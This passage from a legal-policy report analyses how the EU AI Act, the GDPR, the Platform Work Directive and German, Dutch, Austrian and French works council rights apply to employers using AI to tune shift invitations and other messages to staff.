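Software that is legal under Article 5 may still count as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The classification depends on what the system is for, not on whether it has harmed anyone. Point 4 of the Act's Annex III lists the high-risk uses in employment. It covers recruitment, including targeted job advertisements. It also covers systems that make decisions about the terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour.

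Software that only chooses the wording of a message doesn't clearly fit any of these. Most of point 4 concerns decisions that the employer makes, while this software influences a decision that the employee makes. As a result, software that works out how to persuade an employee to work on a Sunday may not be high-risk, even though software that decides who sees a job advertisement is.

The answer changes if the software also chooses whom to invite, as it does in uplift modelling. If places fill up quickly, employees who aren't invited lose the chance to earn the weekend pay, even if the employer argues that an invitation isn't an assignment. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the key question in the Commission's draft is whether a system materially influences employment decisions, and choosing who gets the offer seems to qualify.

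The clearest case is a system that uses refusals to judge people. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), summarizing the draft, gives the example of software that assesses workers for accepting few shifts or declining tasks. It distinguishes such software from health and safety monitoring and from tools that support workers rather than push them to produce more. Case A is therefore probably not high-risk, but Case B becomes high-risk once it uses its record of refusals to score reliability.

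A system in an Annex III category can avoid the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their behaviour. A contextual bandit that predicts which employees will respond to which appeal profiles them, so this exemption is of little use to an employer who personalizes messages.

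Having a manager approve each message doesn't change the classification either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that human involvement can't alter a system's intended purpose. The draft also treats linked components as one system if together they influence decisions about individuals. A firm therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by running the invitations and the reliability score as separate programs.

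The intended purpose is normally what the vendor states in its instructions and advertising. A vendor that sells a general tool for staff newsletters isn't selling a high-risk system. But an employer that repurposes the tool to decide who gets shifts can legally become the provider and take on a provider's much heavier duties.

Case C also raises the question of whether point 8 of Annex III applies. That point covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It probably doesn't cover a vote on a union or works council. Such a vote is an election in the everyday sense, but the category belongs to a section on justice and democratic processes, and the Act's recitals link it to the right to vote in public elections.

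These answers are provisional. The Commission published the draft in May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, it extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### What employers must tell their staff

An employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs could help trace messages that employees want to contest, although the Act doesn't give employees a right to read the logs.

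Before using a high-risk system, an employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives under Article 26(7) that they will be subject to it. The employer doesn't have to ask for their agreement or show them the messages. A notice such as "we use AI to allocate and promote weekend shifts" would probably be enough, and a parent who read it wouldn't learn why they received the earnings message.

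This modest duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment, to 2 December 2027. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus didn't postpone the bans on manipulation and on inferring emotions.

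The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning. Both versions of the duty cover the people who operate the system for the firm, not those who receive its messages.

Disclosure rules for chatbots are already in force. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Before the Omnibus passed, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) noted that the rule would apply from 2 August 2026 regardless. If software answers an employee's reply to an invitation in Case B, the employee must be able to tell that the manager didn't write the answer.

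The Act requires a visible label on AI-written text, however, only if the text is published to inform the public about matters of public interest. An employer can therefore send staff an ordinary one-way AI-written email under a manager's name without a label. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 50, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and may clarify less obvious cases.

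Article 2(11) lets the EU and its member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than the Act's, and the Commission adds that collective agreements can do the same. A country could, for example, ban employers from using refusals of voluntary work to tune later requests, without requiring proof of harm. The Act also doesn't replace works councils' existing rights over new technology.

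### Fines and complaints

An employer or vendor that breaks an Article 5 ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. If the example firm has a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine is €140 million. The limit for breaking the duties on high-risk systems or chatbots is €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the same firm could be fined up to €60 million. Employees don't receive any of this money, but they may be able to claim compensation under national liability law.

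Each country's market surveillance authorities enforce the Act, much as they enforce product safety rules. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so a union, a former employee or a campaign group could complain on behalf of staff who are afraid to give their names. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that authorities must judge each case on its own circumstances. It is unclear whether any authority has yet applied the manipulation ban to an employer's messages to its staff.

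A complainant would also have trouble gathering evidence, because the firm holds the message versions it rejected, the response data and the reasons for its targeting. Colleagues could compare the messages they received over several weeks, which might reveal a pattern, but they would still have to persuade the authority that significant harm was likely. A complaint that the firm analysed employees' voices or faces to choose its messages would be much easier to win, because the complainant would need to show only that the firm did it.

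## What do data protection and platform-work rules add?

An employee who challenges a tuned message under the AI Act has to show that significant harm was at least likely. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, doesn't require this. A parent who objects to the earnings message in Case B only has to show that the firm used data it had no right to use, such as the list of dependants on the health plan, not that the message was manipulative or that it worked. The firm must also be able to show that it complied, which helps an employee who can't inspect the software.

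But the GDPR covers only data about identifiable people, so it does little to restrict a firm that sends everyone the same message and counts total acceptances. The experiments on the public suggest that such a message can still persuade.

### Finding a legal ground

A firm needs one of six legal grounds for every use of personal data. Consent is one, but the EU's privacy regulators rarely accept it from employees, who can also withdraw it at any time.

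Another ground covers data that a firm needs to perform a contract, such as bank details for paying wages. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice of the EU read this ground narrowly, asking whether the processing was objectively indispensable to the contract. The weekend shifts in Case B are voluntary, so the firm can honour every employment contract without persuading anyone to work them. In Case A, a legal duty to train staff in safety may justify recording who has finished the course, but it would hardly justify testing which wording embarrasses people into finishing.

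That mostly leaves "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for the tuning itself. The firm must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and not override its employees' interests. Filling shifts is a lawful interest, but proving that the firm needs the data is harder. In the Meta case the Court asked whether the company could have achieved its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Personal data added only about 5% to the effect of the British political conversations, so a firm would struggle to show that it needs family data to fill a rota.

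The firm could reply that the plain invitation is less effective, even if only slightly. The case would then depend on the balance of interests, where the GDPR gives weight to what people reasonably expect. Few employees who register a child for health insurance expect the firm to use that fact to get them to work on Saturday.

### Reusing personnel data

A firm that collects data for one purpose may generally reuse it only for a compatible one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, the relationship between the firm and the person, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and used them in decisions about their jobs.

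For Case B, the rules probably lead to these answers, though courts have yet to test most of them:

| Data | Why the firm has it | May the optimizer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rota, site and qualifications | To plan work | Yes, to decide who could fill the shift |
| Total acceptances for each version | To compare messages | Yes, this is the safest way to tune |
| A person's past answers to invitations | To fill earlier shifts | Probably, to send fewer invitations to people who always decline; doubtful for finding the appeal they give in to |
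| Start date | To administer the contract | Doubtful for choosing an appeal |
| Dependants on the health plan | To provide insurance | No |
| Requests for pay advances | To run payroll | No |
| Sick leave | To pay sick pay | No, and health data have extra protection |

The list of dependants could reveal an employee's sexual orientation, which the GDPR also specially protects. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can indirectly reveal this information. A firm that feeds such a list into its software may therefore be processing specially protected data without intending to.

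### Transparency and fairness

The firm must tell employees why it uses their data, on what legal ground, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights employees have. If it wants to reuse existing data, it must tell employees before it starts. "We process personal data to improve communications" would be too vague. It would be better to explain that software uses employees' answers to past invitations to choose the wording of new ones. An employee would learn more from that than from the AI Act's notice about high-risk systems.

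Employees can also ask for a copy of their data, which they should normally receive within a month. The copy should include predictions about them, such as a label showing that someone tends to respond to messages about earnings. Employees can use this to uncover targeting that they could otherwise only guess at by comparing messages with colleagues.

The Commission has proposed a change that could weaken this right. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus package but, unlike the amendments to the AI Act, was still before the European Parliament in mid-November 2026. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed rules to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used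 access requests to learn how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose data. The researchers think drivers would find it harder to get such a result under the proposed rules. This is a legal judgement from a union-backed institute, but the risk is clear, because an employee who asks why a message targeted them usually has a dispute in mind.

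The GDPR also requires fairness, the principle that comes closest to covering the message itself. In guidance on system design, the regulators ask firms not to deceive people, not to exploit their needs or vulnerabilities, and to make up for imbalances of power. The false claim that only two places are left would count as deception. But the principle is broad, and an authority will usually find it easier to prove that a firm used the wrong data.

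### When an employee objects

Suppose a parent in Case B writes to the firm, explains that they look after two children at weekends, and objects to its use of their data to choose messages. The right to object covers processing based on legitimate interests, including profiling. The firm must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the employee's interests, and the employee can ask it to suspend the processing while the firm decides.

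The firm would have trouble finding compelling grounds, because it can still send the parent the plain invitation. Without such grounds, it should stop predicting which appeal works on the parent and delete the predictions it has. Deletion is easy with a simple bandit algorithm, which stores counts. If the parent's acceptance raised a version's counts from 121 and 881 to 122 and 881, the firm can subtract one from the first count.

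The objection doesn't stop the invitations themselves, which the firm can send using little more than a work address and the rota. Customers have a stronger right, since they can stop direct marketing without giving a reason, but a shift invitation probably isn't marketing. Objecting also creates a record of who objected. The firm should have its data protection officer, who has a duty of confidentiality, handle objections and keep them from the manager who sends the invitations.

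### Automated decisions and impact assessments

The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing between two wordings is probably not significant enough. Deciding who gets the offer of paid weekend work might be, and a reliability score based on refusals is riskier still. According to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a decision can count as automated even when a person takes part, if that person has no real influence on the outcome. In that case, a bank's staff decided on a loan after software had produced a credit score. The same reasoning could apply to a manager who approves promotions by following the software's ranking.

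In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery firms Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each for using systems that scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results.

A firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The regulators list nine warning signs and consider two usually enough to require an assessment. Case B has at least two, because it profiles people and because the regulators class employees as vulnerable due to the power imbalance. The firm must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and plan safeguards. It should also seek the views of employees or their representatives "where appropriate", but it doesn't have to publish the assessment.

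### Data about union membership

The GDPR generally bans processing data that reveal trade union membership. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, though this is a weak basis at work, and for duties under employment law, such as deducting union dues from pay where the law provides for it. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, unlike the AI Act's ban on inferring union membership. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR ban applies whether or not the information is correct. Software that wrongly labels a European employee as a likely union member based on their clicks could therefore break it.

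The law is less clear about people who support a union but haven't joined, because the GDPR mentions only union membership. A lawyer could argue that such support reveals a political opinion or philosophical belief, which also has special protection, but this is harder to establish for a worker who simply wants better pay.

### National rules under Article 88

Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or collective agreement. These rules must include suitable measures to protect employees' dignity and rights. In 2023 the Court of Justice considered a rule from the German state of Hesse in a dispute about livestreaming teachers' lessons. It held that a national rule can't merely repeat the GDPR's general conditions, and that courts must disregard one that does unless it qualifies as a legal basis in some other way. The ruling cast doubt on Germany's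 federal rule, which is worded much the same. Countries can still give employees extra protection from AI-tuned messages, but only through specific rules, such as a ban on using family data to choose which messages an employee gets.

In a second German case, a company sent real employee data to its American parent to test the personnel software Workday. A works agreement allowed the transfer of some data, but the company sent more, including salary and marital status. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must comply with the rest of the GDPR and that judges can review them fully. The Federal Labour Court then awarded the employee €200 in 2025. The same award to all 10,000 employees of the example firm would cost it €2 million. The firm could also face a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, or €80 million if its turnover is €2 billion.

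### The Platform Work Directive

The clearest examples of tuned messages to workers come from delivery and ride-hailing apps. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) adds stricter rules for such companies. It covers companies that organize paid work at a customer's request through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The example firm isn't one of them, so the directive doesn't apply to Case B.

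Article 7 of the EU Platform Work Directive bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a person's emotional or psychological state. The ban covers more than biometric data, including signs of worry in a message to the support chat. Platforms also may not process private conversations, infer union membership, or use personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a right such as joining a union. Article 7 has no exception for consent, and it protects self-employed couriers as well as employees.

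Platforms also may not collect data about people who aren't offering or performing work at the time. This could be a problem for a system like DoorDash's, which learns which off-duty couriers respond to a request to start work. In the EU, recording that a courier ignored such a message on a day off looks like a breach. A platform might argue that it records only who logs on, and that logging on is an offer to work. It would still learn by elimination who stayed away, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat that as collecting data.

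The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers". This is the closest EU law comes to banning messages tuned to pressure workers, and it applies even without deception or significant harm. The articles don't define undue pressure. One reminder to a driver who is €10 short of an earnings target would probably be acceptable, while a new reminder at every attempt to log off might not be. Like Article 7, the rule extends to systems whose decisions affect workers "in any manner", so it covers the software that picks the reminders.

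However, the pressure rule protects only people who have an employment relationship with the platform, and many couriers work as contractors. Under the directive, the law must presume that a person is an employee if the facts point to direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. But a contractor who objects to the prompts may first have to establish that they are an employee. Platforms that break the data rules face fines up to the GDPR's maximum, while each country sets its own penalties for undue pressure.

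Workers can demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, with written reasons for the most serious ones. They can also ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Only a person may suspend or close an account. The rights to explanation and review probably don't cover the wording of a prompt, because the articles that grant them lack the phrase "in any manner". Platforms must still tell workers in writing what kinds of decisions their software makes, including minor ones, and must give the impact assessment to workers' representatives. They must also provide a private way for workers to contact each other, which would let couriers compare the prompts they receive.

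Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) lists Italy, Slovakia and Estonia among those that met it. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) groups with them. About half of the remaining countries were debating bills on 1 December, and France was still drafting one. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so a courier in Paris generally can't sue a platform for breaking it. French courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

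### Extending the rules to all workers

Legal scholars and politicians have called for similar rules in ordinary workplaces. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that a system can comply with data protection law and still put excessive pressure on staff. They want employers to assess the risks to workers' autonomy before and during a system's use. Such assessments would cover weekend invitations better than the GDPR does, since a firm can tune a guilt-inducing message without using any personal data.

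The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) is a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law, which Parliament can't introduce itself. Parliament passed it on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, and Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* describes the reply as vague about the Commission's intentions.

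The European Commission plans to address the subject in a Quality Jobs Act. According to its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it consulted unions and employers until 28 September on five areas, including algorithmic management. Germany's employers' confederation, BDA (2026), opposes new rules, arguing that they would fragment the law further and put the economic gains from AI at risk. Unions want binding rules and, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), were already asking the Commission to rework the act before its planned publication on 15 December.

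The Commission says it aims to make automated decisions more transparent and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. An act limited to those aims might not cover Case B, where the employee makes the decision and the software only tries to influence it. To cover such messages, the Commission would have to copy the platform directive's ban on undue pressure, including the words "in any manner".

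## What can works councils do about it?

Works councils in Germany can already block employer measures on certain subjects without proving harm or waiting for a Quality Jobs Act. Whether they can block software that optimizes messages to employees depends mostly on whether it records what individual employees do.

### The right to block monitoring tools

The Works Constitution Act, the law on works councils in Germany's private sector, lists these subjects in section 87(1). Number 6 covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation. German labour courts have long read "designed to" as "able to", so it doesn't matter whether the employer plans to monitor anyone. Südwesttextil, a textile employers' association, accepts this reading in its position paper *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), which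 states that number 6 covers every AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible.

A message optimizer usually makes individual employees' behaviour traceable. In Case B, the software stores who received which invitation, when they opened it and whether they accepted. A manager could sort that list by name and find the people who have declined five Saturdays in a row. In Case A, the software records who has ignored three reminders. In *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, the law firm CMS tells employers to work out which behaviour a tool makes traceable, and gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, whose automatic minutes show who said what in a meeting. Copilot's record is a by-product, but an optimizer needs such a record to personalize messages.

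If the employer and works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the labour court appoints an independent chair if the sides can't agree on one. The chair votes only if the other members tie. The employer pays all the costs, which gives it some reason to settle early.

The committee's award has the same effect as an agreement between the employer and the council. It applies directly to employees, who can't waive their rights under it unless the council agrees. This protects them better than consent under the GDPR, because a manager can't talk a cautious employee into giving up these rights.

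### ChatGPT in Hamburg

The best-known German ruling on AI and works councils went against the council. A global medical technology company let its employees voluntarily use ChatGPT and similar tools for work, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). After the company published guidelines on its intranet, the council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction to prohibit the use of the tools and have the guidelines removed.

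The court refused on 16 January 2024. According to Bird & Bird, it saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the software voluntarily and only through a web browser. It also found that the guidelines did not trigger the council's right over employees' conduct.

The Hamburg ruling gives an employer little support for launching a message optimizer without the council. In Hamburg the employees chose whether to use the AI, and the employer didn't see what they did with it, whereas in Case B the employer runs the AI to learn from what employees do. The ruling was also an interim decision by a first-instance court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

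### A tool that stores no names

A firm could try to design its test so that number 6 doesn't apply. It could send one version of the shift invitation to 5,000 employees and another to 5,000 others, count only the total clicks on each version's link, and keep no list of who received which. The rota would show who accepted a shift but not which message they had read. The firm could still find the version that works better across the workforce, but it couldn't match appeals to individuals. It would probably not lose much, since personalization seems to add so little. A right that pushes employers towards this design is useful even if the council never has to use it.

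Totals can still expose individuals in small groups. If a dashboard shows that five of the six people in a team have finished the safety course, the team knows who hasn't. German courts have applied number 6 to group data where the pressure on the group reaches each member. The reminder "your team is the last to finish" relies on that pressure.

If the tool really stores nothing about individuals, the council has to rely on other rights. The strongest for Case B is number 3 of section 87(1), which covers any temporary extension of normal working hours and has no exception for volunteers. The council can therefore refuse to agree to the extra weekend shifts until the firm settles how it will invite people, and the conciliation committee can decide whether the council is asking too much.

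Number 1, on the conduct of employees, is less useful. Courts apply it to rules about how people behave together at work, such as dress codes, but not to instructions about the work itself. The Federal Labour Court doesn't require a binding rule. A measure that aims to steer behaviour can be enough, so a nudge could in principle qualify. But Number 1 would fit messages about keeping the kitchen tidy better than messages about finishing a course or taking a shift, which are closer to the work itself.

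In Case C, the survey about employees' "concerns" involves a different right. Under section 94, staff questionnaires need the council's approval, and the committee decides any dispute about their contents. A firm might reply that the section protects people from intrusive questions about themselves and doesn't cover a voluntary, anonymous opinion poll. That reply is weaker if the firm uses an employee's answers to choose the next message it sends them.

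Employees can also start the process themselves. Under sections 84 and 85, anyone who feels that the employer has treated them unfairly can complain, and the employer may not penalize them for it. If the council and the employer disagree about whether the complaint is justified, the council can take it to the conciliation committee, whose award is binding unless the complaint concerns a legal entitlement. A parent could complain that the earnings message was unfair even if the firm had broken no law, although it is uncertain how a committee would deal with a complaint about wording. If 5% of a workplace's employees support a proposal, the council must put it on its agenda within two months.

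### Finding out in time

These rights are of little use to a council that doesn't know about the software. Section 90 requires the employer to inform the council in due time of plans for working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and to consult it early enough for its suggestions to influence the plan. It doesn't give the council a veto. The firm in Case B uses the software to staff its weekends, which is a reason to treat it as a working procedure, even if a vendor might argue that a tool for staff newsletters isn't one.

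Section 80(3) lets the council bring in an expert. Normally the council must show that it needs one, but when it has to assess AI, the Act treats the need as given. The council must still agree the details with the employer. These AI provisions came into force on 18 June 2021 (Digital Policy Alert, *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use*), more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

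The expert wouldn't have to understand how the language model works inside. Ranft and Wannöffel (2026), in *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, recommend that councils focus on following how AI is introduced, because even developers often can't fully explain what a neural network does. For tuned messages, the expert should ask for the measure that the software maximizes, the list of data it receives, the instructions to the language model and the log of versions sent. The bandit algorithm is easier to inspect than the model, since anyone can read the two numbers it keeps for each version.

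A council can also act too early. *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb* (Albrecht, 2026) describes a case in which a railway company planned to merge departments and introduce new software, which would lead to dismissals and transfers. The dispute was about whether a conciliation committee could rule on the AI systems as well as help negotiate the restructuring. On 31 August 2026, the Cologne Regional Labour Court ruled that it could not. The court thought the planned AI would probably trigger section 87(1), but the restructuring talks had to come first, because only then would it be certain which systems the company would use.

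Buying a message optimizer seldom involves a restructuring. The need for rules would probably be concrete enough for a committee once the firm decides to introduce a particular product. Until then, the council can only ask questions and make suggestions.

### Consent, dignity and consultation elsewhere

| Country | What the employer needs | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Agreement, for tools able to monitor individuals | A conciliation committee decides |
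| Netherlands | Consent, for rules on staff data and for systems able to track behaviour | The employer can ask a court for permission |
| Austria | Consent, for controls that affect human dignity | The council's refusal stands |
| France | Consultation, for new technology | The employer can go ahead after the consultation |

The Dutch right, in Article 27 of the Works Councils Act, would cover most optimizers for much the same reason as the German one. If an employer goes ahead without the council's consent or a court's permission, the council can have the decision annulled, provided it objects within a month.

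The Austrian veto is stronger but narrower. According to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), a control system that affects human dignity is unlawful without a works agreement. This rule seems likely to cover software that combines an employee's past refusals with family data to learn which appeals they give in to, but not a record of who has finished the safety course.

French law gives the works council (CSE) no veto, but French judges have suspended AI tools that employers introduced without completing the consultation. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes one such case. In January 2024, a company told its CSE about new software that used AI. The council asked several times for a formal consultation, but the company considered it unnecessary, and the council sued in June. When the company opened the consultation in September, it was already running some of the tools in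 what it called a pilot phase. On 14 February 2025, the Nanterre court held that this phase went beyond a simple experiment and was a first implementation, and it suspended the tools until the consultation ended.

By that reasoning, an A/B test on real employees in Case B would need prior consultation because the messages already influence who works on Saturday, though a test on simulated employees probably wouldn't. According to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*, it remains unclear whether a very limited test requires consultation, since the Nanterre court seems to require it only after the first concrete experiments.

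Later, in July 2025, the Créteil court suspended generative AI tools at a press group, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. In a case against the press group Infopro, the journalists' union SNJ reports, the court ordered management to switch off its generative AI tools until the consultation was over or pay €1,000 a day, and to pay each council €5,000 in damages. A penalty of €7,000 a week would do little to deter a large employer. In the earlier example, tuned invitations let the firm avoid a pay raise that would have cost $17,600 per weekend.

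Courts haven't required consultation for every AI tool. In February 2026, the Paris court found that Copilot 365, which helps employees with some of their tasks, did not require it, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*. An order from Nanterre two weeks earlier had reached the opposite conclusion, and CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that a tool's effects matter more than its technology. If so, an assistant that helps a communications officer draft emails resembles Copilot, while software that changes how many weekends people work should require consultation.

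Skills software, which records what employees can do, has also led to a dispute. Management at CS Group France told its central council in September 2025, for information only, that it was replacing an existing tool with two new ones. The council asked for a consultation, an expert and a suspension. The company paused both tools while awaiting a decision from the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026). CMS notes that French judges have been less consistent about the right to an expert than about consultation itself.

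### Do councils slow down useful tools?

Employers complain that consultation takes too long. Mondaq estimates that it may delay a French launch by a month, or two if the council appoints an expert. If tuned invitations add two percentage points to acceptances, a two-month delay would mean about 1,600 fewer filled shifts for a firm that invites 10,000 employees on each of eight weekends. That is a real loss, though the firm could send plain invitations in the meantime or pay more.

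The company largely caused the long delay in the Nanterre case. After telling the council about the software, it took about eight months to open a consultation that might have lasted two months. An employer that starts consulting on the day it chooses a vendor would lose much less time.

Negotiating a separate agreement for each AI tool would be slow. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2025), a model agreement from a Bavarian business association, proposes one framework agreement for all AI systems, with short supplements for particular ones. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, used a similar sequence for its own 2,500 employees. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* describes how staff first tried out AI in a protected setting, and how the union then made binding agreements meant to encourage more use of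 AI while ruling it out in some cases. A union has unusual reasons to stay on good terms with its staff, so this is only modest evidence about other employers.

The dispute over works councils' rights has become political. In September, dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reported that the union IG Metall had rejected employers' proposals to restrict them. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that Germany's union and employers' confederations agreed in December on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities, but not on the role of co-determination.

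### Are councils too weak?

Fewer than one in ten German workplaces that could elect a works council have one. These are mostly larger workplaces, so councils represent roughly two-fifths of private-sector employees. A company with several councils also has a central works council, which can negotiate on company-wide matters for sites that have no council. That would help when a company uses an AI persuasion system across all its sites, but not in a small company without any council.

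A works council doesn't guarantee rules on AI. Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, reports that 36% of companies use AI, nearly twice the share in the previous survey. Ranft and Wannöffel estimate that only a fraction of workplaces have negotiated rules for it. They also cite surveys by Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, which found that management and councils cooperate on AI in about half of the workplaces surveyed, mostly larger ones in fields such as IT and finance. In the other half, mostly smaller workplaces in manufacturing, transport and logistics, management doesn't regularly involve the council and the two sides disagree more. Weekend shifts are common in transport and logistics, so Case B may be most likely where councils have the least say.

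Lack of expertise is another problem. Ranft and Wannöffel note that council members in small and medium-sized companies often get little or no release from their ordinary jobs, so they lack time to study the technology. An older Austrian report, Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, found that councils made limited use of good laws on employee data, often because they lacked expertise. Grasy, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a handbook for IG Metall's council members, describes many councils as afraid of making mistakes and unsure of the right approach. Training is available, including KI-Campus' free course *KI & Mitbestimmung*, which teaches members to draft an agreement with the help of AI.

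Employees seem to want councils involved. In a representative survey of 2,002 employees by the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer, which Ranft and Wannöffel cite, people trusted works councils more than any other group to introduce AI in employees' interests. But nobody seems to have compared workplaces with and without a council to see whether employers send less manipulative messages where there is one.

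Some critics think the law is out of date. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, Kuttner (2026) says that the Works Constitution Act looks only into the past, and wants employers to be required to introduce AI in stages, from a demonstration to a proof of concept, a pilot and a full launch. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) argues that councils are doing their best but will need standards that apply beyond a single company. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) also calls for new rules on co-determination. Public employees have staff councils under separate laws. The federal staff council law has no rules on AI, and Zöllner's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (2024) reports that some observers want lawmakers to add them.

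A council can also be the target. The nearest German equivalent of Case C is a campaign before a council election. Section 20 of the Act forbids anyone to influence the election through threats or promises, but the Federal Labour Court held in 2017 that employers don't have to be strictly neutral. An employer who tuned messages against one list of candidates would probably stay within the law if the messages contained no threats or promises. The sitting council could still object under number 6 to the individual records used to tune them.

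### What an agreement could contain

Neither IG Metall's handbook nor the model agreement by Ranft and Wannöffel has a section on messages that try to influence employees. Both deal mainly with monitoring, data, training, pay and job security. Grasy warns that the usual tools of older IT agreements, such as lists of permitted data, access rights and limits on links between systems, are no longer enough for AI. Those tools would keep health plan data out of software that tunes messages, but they would not limit what the software learns to write.

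An agreement for the example firm could combine clauses from these documents with some new ones:

1. It covers any system that chooses or rewrites staff messages based on responses. The vbw model uses the AI Act's definition of AI, which would leave out a campaign that a person tests by hand.
2. Before launch, the employer completes a form, like the checklist in Grasy's handbook, that names the action it wants, the measure it will maximize, the data and the vendor.
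3. The software may use site, rota and qualifications, and nothing about family, health, pay or union activity. It reports results only for groups of at least 50 people.
4. The employer and the council approve a pool of drafts together. The sentences on pay, hours and the right to decline stay in every version. Every message written by AI carries a label, a subject that the model by Ranft and Wannöffel also covers.
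5. Nobody who decides on pay, promotion or contracts can see who declined. Employees can switch the invitations off without their manager finding out.
6. The software may shift messages between approved drafts by itself. A new target, data source or language model needs the council's agreement.
7. The firm starts with a pilot at one site and an outside survey of employees who accepted, including whether they regret it.

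The pilot would provide little evidence about which message works. With 1,000 employees and two versions, the firm could reliably detect only a rise in acceptances from 10% to about 16% or more. The pilot would be more useful for finding out whether the software uses only the permitted data, how many people cancel, and what they complain about.

The sixth clause is likely to cause the most argument. A bandit algorithm changes what it sends every day, so it would be useless if the council had to approve each change. But if the council approved the software only once, it would have no control over later changes. A workable compromise is to fix the pool of drafts and let the algorithm vary how often it sends each one, though a vendor whose product writes a new message for each person would have to change the product.

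Either side can normally end such an agreement with three months' notice. On subjects where the conciliation committee has the final say, the agreement's rules stay in force until a new agreement replaces them, so a firm can't escape them just by cancelling.

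## What may an employer say in a union campaign?

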